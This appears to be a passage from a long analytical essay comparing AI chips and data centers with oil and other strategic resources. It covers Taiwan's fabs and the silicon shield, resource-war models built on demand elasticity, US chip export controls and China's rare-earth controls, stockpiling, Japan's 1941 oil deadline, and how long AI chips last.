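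Governments and customers can speed this up. In early 2024, TSMC's chairman expected the second Arizona fab to open in 2027 or 2028. He said the choice of technology depended on customers' demand and probably on American subsidies, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Sees a Delay in 3nm Fab in Arizona*. Two years later, TSMC moved the date up from 2028 to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner, Focus Taiwan reports.

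Chipmakers name each generation of their technology after a length in nanometers, with smaller numbers for newer generations, though the number no longer measures anything on the chip. TSMC's first Arizona fab makes 4-nanometer chips, with a share of working chips comparable to its plants in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment in Arizona*. The second is due to start making 3-nanometer chips in late 2027, and a Japanese plant in 2028. TSMC has made 3-nanometer chips in Taiwan since late 2022 and 2-nanometer chips since late 2025, according to TrendForce.

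TSMC will start making 3-nanometer chips in Arizona nearly five years after it did in Taiwan. This delay affects AI directly, because Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a 4-nanometer process and its newer Rubin chips use a 3-nanometer one. Once TSMC finishes every fab it has announced for Arizona, the state will have about 30 percent of the company's capacity for 2-nanometer and newer chips. Intel also makes advanced chips in Arizona, and Samsung makes them in South Korea, but neither produces many of the leading AI chips.

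A data center can be built much faster. In 2024, Elon Musk's xAI turned an empty appliance factory in Memphis into the first stage of its Colossus 1 data center in 122 days. But few companies find a suitable existing building, and many have to wait years for enough power.

The chips inside a data center are even easier to move. In December 2022, Elon Musk had more than 700 server racks moved out of a Twitter data center in Sacramento in three days, according to Walter Isaacson's biography. The service was unstable for two months, and Musk later called the move a mistake. But an owner that expected an invasion would probably accept a few outages, and could empty a data center within weeks if it had somewhere else to plug in the machines.

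### Taiwan's fabs as a prize

Taiwan is the hard case because its fabs are valuable, cannot move for years and stand on land that China claims. In the model, oil near a border tempts an attacker, who can capture it by moving the border a little. China could not capture Taiwan's advanced fabs that way, even though the Taiwan Strait is only about 130 kilometers wide at its narrowest. It could seize Kinmen, a Taiwanese-held island within sight of the Chinese city of Xiamen, but the advanced fabs are all on the main island, and China would have to launch a full invasion by sea to get them.

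Even if China successfully invaded Taiwan, it would still lack much of what the fabs there need. In 2022, Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN that an invasion would make the plants inoperable because they depend on constant contact with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, spare parts and software. Liu had an interest in discouraging an attack, but people outside the company can also see that the plants depend on foreign suppliers. In 2024, Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable the most advanced lithography machines.

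The Soviet Union struggled to move German industry after 1945. It dismantled thousands of factories and shipped the machinery east, where much of it rusted beside the railway tracks. It then kept some of the remaining plants running in Germany, and in October 1946 it deported more than 2,000 German specialists, with their families, to work in Soviet industry. China might likewise get some use out of Taiwan's chip factories if it could keep the engineers. Scholars disagree on how much conquerors can gain from industrial economies. Peter Liberman found that occupiers have extracted a great deal from them, while Stephen Brooks argued that conquest is much less profitable when production is spread across many countries.

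China can also acquire some of the engineers' knowledge without a war. In 2017, its leading chipmaker, SMIC, hired Liang Mong-song, a former TSMC research executive, as joint chief executive. Within five years SMIC was making 7-nanometer chips.

The model of Caselli and colleagues assumes that one country gains whatever the other loses. This is roughly true of oil but not of fabs, so the model needs one change to fit them. If the fabs are worth 10, and an invader has a 60 percent chance of taking them but could use only a tenth of their value, the defender expects to lose 6 while the invader expects to gain only 0.6, far less than a war cost of 3.

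On these numbers, the fabs have little effect on *x*. They affect *c*<sub>A</sub> more, because a war would interrupt China's own supply of chips and might bring in the United States. That is the basis of the "silicon shield", a phrase the journalist Craig Addison made popular around 2000 for the idea that Taiwan's chip industry protects it from attack.

The shield has weakened in both respects. In November 2024, TSMC stopped making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers under pressure from Washington, so China now has less to lose if those production lines stop. The United States will also have less to lose as the Arizona fabs open, though it would still depend heavily on Taiwan even with 30 percent of the newest capacity.

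Some people in China see the fabs as worth seizing. In 2022 Chen Wenling, an economist at a Chinese state think tank, said in a speech that China must seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions on China like those on Russia. This was one economist's view, and it treated seizure as a response to sanctions rather than a reason to start a war. But it shows that a supply cutoff could make capture look more attractive, even if the plants then turned out to be hard to run.

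Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed in a US Army journal in 2021 that Taiwan should threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded, so that China could not capture them. The threat is hard to believe because carrying it out after an invasion had begun would no longer prevent it, and would ruin the island's main industry for whoever lived there afterwards. The threat may also be unnecessary. Chen Ming-tong, then Taiwan's intelligence chief, told legislators in 2022 that China could not make advanced chips with captured plants. In 2023, after an American congressman mentioned the idea of blowing up TSMC, Taiwan's defense minister replied that the armed forces would not tolerate it.

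The dispute over Taiwan is much older than the island's chip industry. The People's Republic of China has claimed Taiwan since 1949 and shelled Kinmen in 1954 and 1958, decades before Morris Chang founded TSMC in 1987. That claim would remain if the fabs were destroyed or all moved to Arizona.

Kikuta's finding is still a warning for Taiwan, because chips have made contested land more valuable, as a giant oil discovery does. But the comparison is loose, because an oil discovery is sudden and the oil goes to whoever holds the land, whereas Taiwan's chip industry grew over decades and might not survive a conquest. Oil companies also often hold back from drilling in disputed waters, while TSMC has kept building its newest fabs in Taiwan.

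Moving chip production out of Taiwan could affect when China acts against Taiwan, but it is unclear whether China would act sooner or later. If Chinese leaders think that the United States would defend Taiwan mainly for its chips, they have a reason to wait until more production has moved. But they have a reason to act while most production is still in Taiwan if they want to deprive American AI companies of chips.

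### Hosting a data center and owning an oil well

The owner of a fixed asset is vulnerable to the host government as well as to foreign armies. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described how a company's bargaining power fades once it has invested in a foreign country. A government has to offer an oil company good terms before it drills, but once the company has wells it cannot move, the government can raise taxes or take them over. Saudi Arabia acquired the American-owned oil company Aramco in stages between 1973 and 1980, and oil production continued.

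A government that hosts a data center gains less power over the owner than it would over an oil company. The owner cannot move the land, the grid connection or the building, but the chips wear out and fall behind newer ones within a few years. Leicht points out that the host then has to go back to its foreign supplier for new ones. With each new generation of chips, the supplier regains much of the bargaining power that an oil company loses for good.

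Day-to-day control of a data center is also divided. The host government can cut the power or send in the police. The owner of the chips can lock out users, and a company running its model there can delete that copy from abroad. The work continues only if all three cooperate. In the Emirates, G42 was to buy and run many of the chips itself, which would give the host more control than it has over an American company's data center. G42 would still need American export licenses for the next generation of chips.

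Leicht argues that hosts could still gain some leverage. A major oil power in the 2010s had around 5 percent of world production, and in 2025 Leicht thought the Emirates might eventually reach 5 to 10 percent of world compute. A host with that share could cut supply and blame power shortages or repairs, as oil exporters have done. It could also sell capacity to countries that had fallen behind in AI and had no time to build their own data centers.

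The most drastic option Leicht describes is for the host country to seize the chips and change sides. In normal times this would be self-defeating, since the host would get no more chips. In a serious confrontation between the United States and China, the equivalent of two million H100s might be worth losing future supplies. Two million was Leicht's best-case figure for the Emirates by 2026, and it now looks far too high. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would hold perhaps an eighth of that, judging by the OpenAI site in Abilene.

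After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, sanctions required Western leasing companies to take back the planes they had rented to Russian airlines. Russia kept about 400 of them, worth roughly $10 billion, and its airlines have kept many flying with parts smuggled in or stripped from other planes. Seized AI chips could probably also run for some time without the manufacturer's support, unless the owner could disable them remotely.

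A dispute over the chipmaker Nexperia in 2025 shows what can happen when two countries each host part of a production chain. Nexperia is based in the Netherlands and has a Chinese owner. In September, the Dutch government took control of the company's major decisions because it feared the owner would move technology and production out of Europe. China responded by banning exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which packages most of the company's chips. Carmakers ran short of parts within weeks. China then began allowing exports again, and in November the Dutch government suspended its order.

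## Resources with and without substitutes

Nexperia's chips are simple and cost a few cents each, and other companies make close substitutes. Carmakers still ran short, because they test a new part before putting it in a car, and testing can take months.

Substitutability therefore depends on the quality of the alternative, its cost and the delay in switching to it. Economists usually measure the combined effect with the elasticity of demand, the percentage fall in the quantity demanded when the price rises by one percent. Demand is elastic if this figure is above 1 and inelastic if it is below 1. Users who have a good alternative switch to it when the price rises, so their demand is elastic. Demand also becomes more elastic over time. When gasoline becomes expensive, a driver can only drive a little less this month, but can buy an electric car within a few years.

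### A choice between buying and invading

Elasticity matters for war because it determines whether a resource becomes more or less valuable to capture as it runs out. *A Dynamic Theory of Resource Wars* (Acemoglu, Golosov and colleagues, 2011) models two countries, a seller with a limited stock of some resource and a buyer with none. In each period the buyer first decides how much to spend on arms, then either buys some of the resource at the market price or invades. An invader captures a fraction *w* of the remaining stock, and the fighting destroys the rest. Spending more on arms raises *w*. After a war the buyer never has to pay for the resource again, so it gains the money it would have spent buying it.

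If the elasticity is a constant *σ* and the quantity is *x*, the price is proportional to *x*<sup>−1/σ</sup>. Total value is price times quantity, so it is proportional to *x*<sup>1−1/σ</sup>. Halving the supply then has opposite effects on either side of *σ* = 1:

| Elasticity | Price after supply halves | Total value after supply halves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times as high | 2 times as high |
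| 1 | 2 times as high | Unchanged |
| 2 | 1.41 times as high | About 71 percent of what it was |

Suppose the buyer expects to pay $10 billion for the remaining stock, while an invasion that captures all of it would cost $15 billion, so buying is cheaper. Once half the stock is gone, buying the rest would cost $20 billion if the elasticity is 0.5, and invading becomes cheaper. If the elasticity is 2, the cost of buying falls to about $7.1 billion, and the buyer has less reason to invade than before.

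But when a resource is hard to replace, losing some of it in the fighting also does more harm. At an elasticity of 0.5, a buyer that captures half the stock for nothing is as well off as one that pays the market price for all of it, so war leaves it better off only if it captures more than half, even if arms are free. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists for every constant elasticity *σ* below 1. It works out at *σ*<sup>σ/(1−σ)</sup>, which is 77 percent at an elasticity of 0.1. A country that depends heavily on a resource therefore has more to gain from a war that leaves the resource intact, but less from one that destroys much of it.

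### How a seller can prevent a war or cause one

In the model's first version, many competing companies own the resource. None of them will leave it in the ground to prevent a war, since a competitor would sell more. If demand is inelastic and the buyer can capture enough of the resource, war is inevitable. Companies that expect an invasion in ten years sell everything before then, which shrinks the stock and gives the buyer a reason to invade sooner. If they can extract as fast as they like, the same reasoning applies to every earlier date, so war breaks out in the first period. Limits on extraction delay the war but don't prevent it. The result holds however terrible the war would be for the seller's country, because no single company can stop it.

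A government that controls price and output can sometimes prevent a war that competing companies would have brought on. When demand is inelastic, it slows extraction so that the stock stays large, and it offers the buyer terms just good enough to make invading pointless.

In other cases the government's control causes a war that a competitive market would have avoided. A government can't commit to offering good terms next year, so the buyer has to arm every year to keep getting them, whereas in a competitive market it would arm only if it were about to attack. The seller indirectly pays for the yearly arming, because it has to offer a better deal to a better-armed buyer. If that cost keeps rising, the seller may eventually prefer war to making another offer.

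Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the model with the War of the Pacific, in which Chile fought Bolivia and Peru from 1879 to 1884 over deposits of nitrate and guano. British farmers had few alternatives to these fertilizers. Bolivia and Chile had agreed in 1866 to share the revenue and in 1872 to regulate the industry jointly, and the failure of these agreements seems to have contributed to the war. But Chile was a rival exporter seeking income, not a customer, so the case supports the role of inelastic demand better than it supports the rest of the model.

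The other case is closer to today's export controls. In the eighth century BC, the Assyrian king Tiglath-Pileser III banned timber exports from Lebanon to Egypt. Egypt had no substitute for tall cedars and responded by supporting rebellions against Assyria in Palestine. Both cases are illustrations that suit the theory, so they can't be used to test it.

### Oil's elasticity

For oil, Acemoglu and colleagues cite short-run elasticities between 0.01 and 0.1 and a long-run elasticity that is higher but still below 1. They give a 2002 study by Dermot Gately and Hillard Huntington as an example of this research. At an elasticity of 0.1, a lasting loss of 5 percent of supply would raise the price by half or more. The 2019 attack on Saudi Arabia removed about that much supply, but the price rose far less, presumably because traders expected a quick repair.

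The long-run figure is probably out of date, since drivers in 2002 could not buy a practical electric car. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that their main results would change if the buyer could switch to another technology, and that the prospect of switching would affect the buyer's decisions from the start. An alternative caps the price. Once the price reaches that cap, it can't rise further as the stock shrinks, so the remaining stock is worth less in total.

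### How well the model fits compute

In the model, the stock can only shrink, whereas the supply of compute is growing fast. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. A country short of chips this year therefore has a reason to wait that a country facing the last of the world's oil would not have.

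An invader would also capture very little. For any elasticity below 1, the model's threshold for *w* is at least 37 percent. The value for a fab cut off from its foreign suppliers would probably be well below that, so the model gives no reason to expect a war to capture fabs, even if demand for chips is very inelastic. There is also no race to sell the resource before an invasion, because nobody is drawing down a fixed stock.

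The seller's commitment problem does apply to AI chips. The US government decides how many advanced chips American companies may sell to China, and it has repeatedly changed its policy, so Chinese buyers have little reason to trust a promise of future supply. China's equivalent of arming is to build its own chip industry, which costs a great deal now but improves its bargaining position later. This is peaceful in itself, but it further weakens Taiwan's silicon shield.

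Elasticity also helps explain how much a cutoff hurts. *The role of markets and preferences on resource conflicts* (Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris, 2018) models people who divide their time between producing one good and grabbing another. If the contested good has a fixed world price, people grab more when there is more of it, but if its price is set locally, scarcity can lead to more grabbing, especially when the other good is a poor substitute. Export controls move China toward the local case because they separate its market for advanced chips from the world's and raise the price there. The model is about appropriation within a community, so it suggests the direction of the effect on states but not its size.

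### Five substitutes for restricted chips

A country that can't buy the newest AI chips can make its own, use older ones, rent chips abroad, improve its algorithms, or train its models on the output of better models, a method called distillation.

| Substitute | Quality | Main cost | Delay | Can the rival still cut it off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic chips | Lower | Factories, extra chips and electricity | Years | Partly, through memory and chipmaking tools |
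| Older or weakened chips | Good enough for some work | Extra chips and electricity | Weeks to months | Yes |
| Chips rented abroad | The same | Rent | Days to weeks | Yes |
| Better algorithms | The same results from less compute | Researchers and experiments | Months to years | Not once they are known |
| Distillation | Some of the better model's skills | Queries and some training | Weeks to months | Partly |

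James (2026) reported in August, in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, that China's own chips are taking over its market. This is weak evidence of their quality, because the US and Chinese governments have both restricted the competition. The average AI chip in China is about half as powerful as the average elsewhere. A company can make up some of the difference by connecting more chips, but it then needs more electricity, more buildings and more memory, and a shortage of memory already limits Huawei's production.

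Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened chip, to stay within American limits on exports to China. It has about 15 percent of an H100's computing speed but slightly faster memory. Training depends mostly on computing speed, while generating answers for users often depends on how quickly a chip can read a model's parameters from memory. The H20 is therefore a poor substitute for the H100 in training but a decent one for serving customers. Washington can also easily withdraw it. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, it halted sales in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later.

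A Chinese company can rent the same chips its competitors use without building a factory or waiting. The House passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler to extend export controls to such remote access (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*). The November 2026 rule on foreign data centers now also requires centers that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba to identify their end users. A company that rents chips instead of buying them therefore still depends on American permission as much as before.

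**Better algorithms** can substitute for some compute. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Anson Ho and colleagues placed AI models on a common scale of ability and compared their scores with the compute used to train them. According to Epoch AI, they found that the training compute needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of a rival's compute could match the rival's current model in about 15 months.

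Other estimates differ widely. An earlier study by Ho and others put the annual gain at about 3 times, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts it at 16 to 60 times for developers catching up to a level others have already reached. The same developer would need about 25 months at the lowest of these rates and 7 at the highest. A reader of the MIRI paper on the forum LessWrong objected that the high estimate depends on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have used enormous compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. Any later model looks efficient by comparison. The upper figures are therefore an unreliable basis for predicting how fast a country under export controls will catch up.

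Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in AI capabilities. Most of the models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and public estimates had typically been too high. But he also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

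*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress. In such a model, a country short of chips falls behind in both training and research. This result follows partly from the assumption that software alone cannot produce runaway progress. Such a country could also copy other people's algorithms, which takes far less compute than inventing them.

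A published algorithm helps the leader too. If one country has ten times as much compute as another and both adopt a method that is six times as efficient, each can do six times as much and the ratio is still ten to one. Better algorithms can therefore substitute for compute when a country wants a model with a particular ability, such as finding software flaws, but they help much less when it wants to be ahead of a rival.

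In **distillation**, a developer asks a strong "teacher" model difficult questions, keeps the useful answers and trains a smaller "student" model on them. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. After translation, these became 10,750 examples in two languages, which the researchers used to train an Alibaba model. Reuters found the project among more than 300 Chinese documents it reviewed, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

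Distillation saves compute because the teacher model generates each difficult answer once and the developer can then reuse it. The student model learns only some of the teacher's skills, though, and its developer still needs chips to train and run it. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Nobody has published a way to separate these factors, and both sides have an interest in the explanation they give. Distillation also leaves a developer dependent on access to a better model. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors, but such use is hard to detect when it resembles ordinary work.

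### Why efficiency can raise demand for compute

In the 1860s the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient. Each task took less coal, but cheaper power led people to use engines for many more tasks. More efficient computing may likewise increase total compute use, depending on how much demand grows as each task gets cheaper.

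Suppose a better algorithm halves both the compute needed for each AI task and the task's price. If the elasticity is σ, customers then want 2<sup>σ</sup> times as many tasks, and the total compute they use changes by a factor of 2<sup>σ−1</sup>. Compute use doubles if σ is 2 and falls to about 71 percent of its earlier level if σ is 0.5.

Nobody seems to have measured the elasticity of demand for AI chips. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026) collects the nearest estimates, which are for ordinary rented computers in the cloud. One study put the elasticity at 1.2 for Amazon's early cloud customers in 2013. Later estimates are below 1. A 2026 study found averages between 0.63 and 0.94 for different groups of machines, and a 2025 study found about 0.5. By the 2013 figure, doubling efficiency would raise the use of compute by about 15 percent, and by the lowest figure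 it would reduce it by 29 percent. Demand for AI could be much more elastic than these later estimates, because companies have little reason to run ordinary cloud tasks such as payroll more often when the price falls.

Two papers give theoretical reasons to expect that. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) separates two effects of cheaper AI, growth in the market and growth in compute per use, and treats the second as more important. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that reasoning models have no natural saturation point, because more compute allows longer reasoning and more corrections. That overstates the case, since customers will stop paying for more compute once the improvement in the answer is worth less than the extra compute costs.

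Spending on compute has risen along with efficiency, but this doesn't show how much of the increase efficiency caused. New models can do work that older ones could not do at any price, so demand would have grown even if efficiency had stayed the same. To measure elasticity, researchers would have to separate the effect of efficiency from the effect of new capabilities.

Analysts often make two claims about compute that can both be true only over different periods. One is that efficiency raises demand for compute, which requires a price elasticity of demand above 1. The other is that compute is so indispensable that a shortage would make it a greater prize, which requires an elasticity below 1. A company with millions of users cannot do without its chips this month, but over several years it can find new uses for compute if prices fall or redesign its products to use less if they rise. A sudden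 cutoff should therefore be more dangerous than a gradual one.

### American chip controls as a test

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022. Four years later, China has partial substitutes. Its companies train competitive models, but Huawei's output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's, and buyers have turned to smuggling to fill part of the gap. By that measure, China has been slow to develop a substitute that would end its dependence on American permission.

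The handling of H200 sales suggests that Beijing cares more about independence than about getting chips quickly. After President Trump agreed to sales of this chip, Washington began reviewing applications one by one in January 2026. It approved ten Chinese buyers, but in July an American official told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). When deliveries began, each company had to keep most of its allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside mainland China, James reports.

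Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, then stopped shipping them without explaining why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Around 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. At $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy only about 80,000 chips, so either customers got most of the 600,000 in other quarters or through other channels, or the count is too high.

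Beijing held back these imports while its own companies were short of compute. In the terms of Acemoglu and colleagues, it is accepting this shortage to gain independence from a seller that cannot commit to future sales. Large imports of H200s would give Chinese companies better chips at once, but they would also take customers away from Huawei and leave China vulnerable the next time Washington reverses its policy.

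### China's rare-earth controls as a test

The roles are reversed for rare earths, where China dominates the supply and the United States is one of the buyers. Rare earths are 17 metals whose uses include strong magnets. In April 2025, China began requiring a license for each export of seven of them, including dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets in electric cars and missiles keep their strength when hot. Within weeks, carmakers were running short of magnets, and Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week in May.

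In October 2025, China announced controls on five more rare earths and extended its rules to foreign products containing Chinese material. After Trump met President Xi Jinping, China suspended these measures for a year. On November 9, 2026, it extended the suspension by only two months, to January 10, 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April licenses are still in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

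China has treated some chip materials in the same way. It has suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until January 27, 2027, but still forbids sales to the American military, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

The US Geological Survey valued American imports of rare-earth metals and compounds at only about $170 million in 2024, not counting finished magnets. Nvidia's licensed sales to China in a single quarter were worth 14 times as much. Rare earths still gave China leverage, because lacking a magnet worth a few dollars can keep a carmaker from finishing a $40,000 car, and the carmaker would pay many times the usual price rather than stop production. In the summer of 2025, the United States lifted new restrictions on chip design software as part of a deal to restore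 rare-earth shipments.

An earlier episode suggests that users can adapt faster than they expect. When China cut rare-earth shipments to Japan in 2010 during a dispute over islands, prices soared. In *Rare Earth Elements and National Security* (2014), the political scientist Eugene Gholz found that some manufacturers then learned to make magnets with less rare-earth material, while others realized they had never needed such strong magnets. But manufacturers make the easiest reductions first, and missile designers have fewer easy options than headphone makers.

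Neither country has faced a complete and lasting cutoff, so both tests probably understate how fast a determined buyer could adapt. China's short suspensions of its controls may slow the search for substitutes, since a buyer who can get cheap Chinese material this month has little reason to sign a long contract with a more expensive supplier. Investors in a new mine or refinery also know that China could lower prices and ruin them. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense responded by guaranteeing the American producer MP Materials a minimum price for ten years. The company's large new magnet factory is due to start in 2028, three years after the controls began.

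## Resources that can be stored

A stockpile is useful only if the resource can be stored without deteriorating. For example, a missile maker with a three-year supply of dysprosium could manage without Chinese export licenses until MP Materials opened its new magnet factory.

Owners can store only a stock, meaning an amount that exists at one moment, such as the oil in a tank. A river's current is a flow, an amount per second, and any water nobody catches runs on to the sea. AI chips are a stock and can sit in a warehouse for years, but the computing they do is a flow, and an unused hour of it is gone. If a cluster of 100,000 chips stands idle for a week, its owner loses 16.8 million chip-hours and can't make them up later, because each chip can run only 24 hours a day.

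### How a reserve can delay a war or hasten it

A country that has stored a resource can keep using it after losing its supplier, which gives it time to negotiate, find another seller or develop a substitute. The supplier knows this, so threatening a cutoff gives it less leverage.

Once the cutoff has begun, the same reserve limits how long the country can wait before acting. The country grows weaker each month, and its supplier cannot credibly promise not to make further demands once the tanks are empty. If the country thinks it will have to fight eventually, it is therefore better off fighting early.

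The deadline for attacking comes well before the reserve runs out, because fighting uses fuel too. Let *R* be the reserve in months of peacetime use, *W* the months of fighting before captured supplies start to arrive, and *m* the ratio of wartime to peacetime fuel use. The latest month in which the country can attack is then *R* − *mW*. With a 24-month reserve, eight months of fighting and fuel use at 1.5 times the peacetime rate, the deadline is month 12. If war tripled fuel use, the deadline would be month zero, and the country would have to attack immediately.

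Stockpiling is also an alternative to conquest. Kelanic argues in *Black Gold and Blackmail* that a great power's strategy depends on how far its own oil production falls short of its needs and how easily an enemy could disrupt its imports. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, summarizes the options as becoming self-sufficient (which includes stockpiling), allying with oil states, and annexing them.

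A country may find it hard to tell whether a rival is stockpiling out of caution or preparing for aggression, because a large reserve can protect an importer from blackmail and an aggressor from sanctions. In testimony to a US congressional commission on China, Collins (2024) called trends in energy production and storage an important signal that a country may be preparing for war.

### Oil, minerals and water in storage

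| Stock | How long it would last | What it loses in storage |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency oil in member countries of the International Energy Agency (IEA) | At least 90 days of net imports, by the agency's rules | Very little |
| Japan's rare metals | 60 days of use for most, 180 for some (targets) | Almost nothing |
| Taiwan's liquefied gas | About 11 days | Some boils off |
| Lake Nasser in Egypt, when full | Nearly three years of Egypt's share of the Nile | 10 billion cubic meters or more a year, by evaporation |

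The 2026 war with Iran led to the largest coordinated use of oil reserves so far. After the war effectively shut the Strait of Hormuz to crude in March, IEA members agreed to release 400 million barrels from their reserves. Enerdata, an energy data company, reports that this equals about 26 days of the strait's normal crude traffic and that members held more than 1.8 billion barrels in government and industry stocks. By late July they had released about 290 million barrels and still had more than 1 billion in emergency stocks, according to ENGINE's *Substantial emergency crude stocks held in reserve* (2026). That is a little over 2 million barrels a day, roughly a tenth of what the strait used to carry, so even a large reserve can replace only part of a lost supply.

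Mineral stockpiles are much smaller. The US National Defense Stockpile held materials worth about $1.3 billion in 2023, a small fraction of its Cold War size. In February 2026 the Trump administration announced a separate reserve for manufacturers, Project Vault, with a $10 billion government loan.

A dam stores water that would otherwise flow downstream. Ethiopia's reservoir on the Blue Nile, filled between 2020 and 2024, holds 74 billion cubic meters, about a year and a half of the river's flow. Egypt called its water supply a red line but did not attack. Egypt had its own reserve in Lake Nasser and the rains were good, so the filling caused no shortage that might have forced it to decide whether to attack.

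### Japan in 1941

The best-known example of a deadline is the one Japan faced in 1941. On July 26, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. The freeze became a full oil embargo, which Britain and the Netherlands joined. Record (2009) writes in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* that the embargo cut off 80 percent of Japan's oil.

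Japan had stockpiled about 54 million barrels of oil, 29 million of them reserved for the navy, according to CIMSEC, a forum on naval affairs. Each year it used about 32 million barrels and made 3 million barrels of synthetic fuel, so the stockpile would have lasted about 22 months. Record similarly estimates that it would have lasted 18 to 24 months under normal use, and less in a major war.

Japanese leaders disagreed about how long their oil would last. On September 6 Teiichi Suzuki, the head of the planning board, said liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, even with strict limits on civilian use. The navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, told the emperor that the fleet could fight for a year and a half. In November Hideki Tojo, by then prime minister, said the military would have no oil in two years. According to Morton's *Japan's Decision for War*, a US Army history,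 army leaders thought Japan already had enough oil to wage war.

A dwindling reserve forces a choice but doesn't determine which one. Nagano first concluded from the shortage that Japan should leave its alliance with Germany and Italy and come to terms with the United States. By September he was arguing that Japan should go down fighting rather than submit.

At the September 6 conference, Japan's leaders agreed to be ready for war by the end of October. On September 24 the army and navy chiefs asked for a decision by October 15, citing supplies and the weather. Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoe wanted to keep negotiating and resigned when Tojo, then war minister, refused. The new government set a deadline of November 25 for the talks, then extended it to November 29. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on December 7.

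Japan's naval strength relative to the United States was declining along with its oil stocks. In late 1941 Japan had 70 percent of the United States' naval tonnage. Based on the two countries' building programs, its planners expected 65 percent in 1942, 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944. This decline would have given Japan a reason to fight sooner even if it had had full oil reserves.

Morton describes the oil shortage as both the main problem for Japan's war planners and the reason the country was moving toward war. Record gives pride as much weight as economics. The United States would lift the embargo only if Japan withdrew from China and Indochina, which Japan's leaders saw as giving up their empire and accepting permanent dependence.

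Meierding does not count the conquest of the Dutch East Indies as an oil war, because Japan was fighting for what it saw as survival rather than profit. Goldberg (2016), in *Article Review 64*, objects that this shows only that states fight over oil when their leaders think the state's existence is at risk. Goldberg also asks why Japan's leaders had no such fear in the 1973 oil crisis. Japan then had only about two months of oil stored, far less than in 1941. But Arab exporters wanted Japan to change its policy toward Israel, not to give up an empire. Japan called on Israel to withdraw from occupied land, and the exporters spared it further cuts.

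The comparison with 1973 suggests that a short reserve leads to war only if the supplier's terms are unacceptable and the country could gain something better by fighting. In 1941, Japan could gain the Dutch East Indies, which had weak defenses and produced enough oil to meet its import needs. The naval balance favored attacking in 1941 over 1943 but made little difference to the choice of month, so oil probably explains the timing of the attack better than the decision to fight.

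### How long AI chips last

The Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which ran from 2012 to 2019, has one of the best records of how chips wear out. *SSH-Net* (2026), a statistical study, reports that 1,127 of Titan's 19,319 chips lost their connection and 3,093 had uncorrectable memory errors. That is roughly 4 percent a year over about six years of operation. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI, assumes a failure rate of 30 percent a year based on the same machine. At that rate, only about a sixth of the chips would have lasted six years without a failure. Nearly four-fifths of Titan's chips had no recorded failure, so the assumption looks much too high.

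Chips may fail more often when they are used to train AI models. During Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, they failed at an annual rate of about 9 percent, according to Tom's Hardware. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a later Meta job, and traces about a third of them to the chips or their memory. With eight chips per server, that is about 3 percent per chip each year.

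Most failures that interrupt a cluster's work don't destroy a chip. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips. If each one destroyed a chip, the cluster would lose 29 percent of its chips in a year. Repairs matter more to an owner that cannot get help from the manufacturer. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, with many failures requiring repair by the vendor.

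Investors also disagree about how long chips stay worth using. The investor Michael Burry estimates two to three years and accuses technology companies of inflating their profits by assuming longer lifespans. Nvidia says its customers use estimates of four to six years. In 2025 Amazon shortened its estimate for some servers while Meta lengthened its own, according to the National Law Review. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces the popular claim that chips last "three years at the most" to an anonymous quotation on social media. Amazon's cloud chief said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100 chips, which date from 2020.

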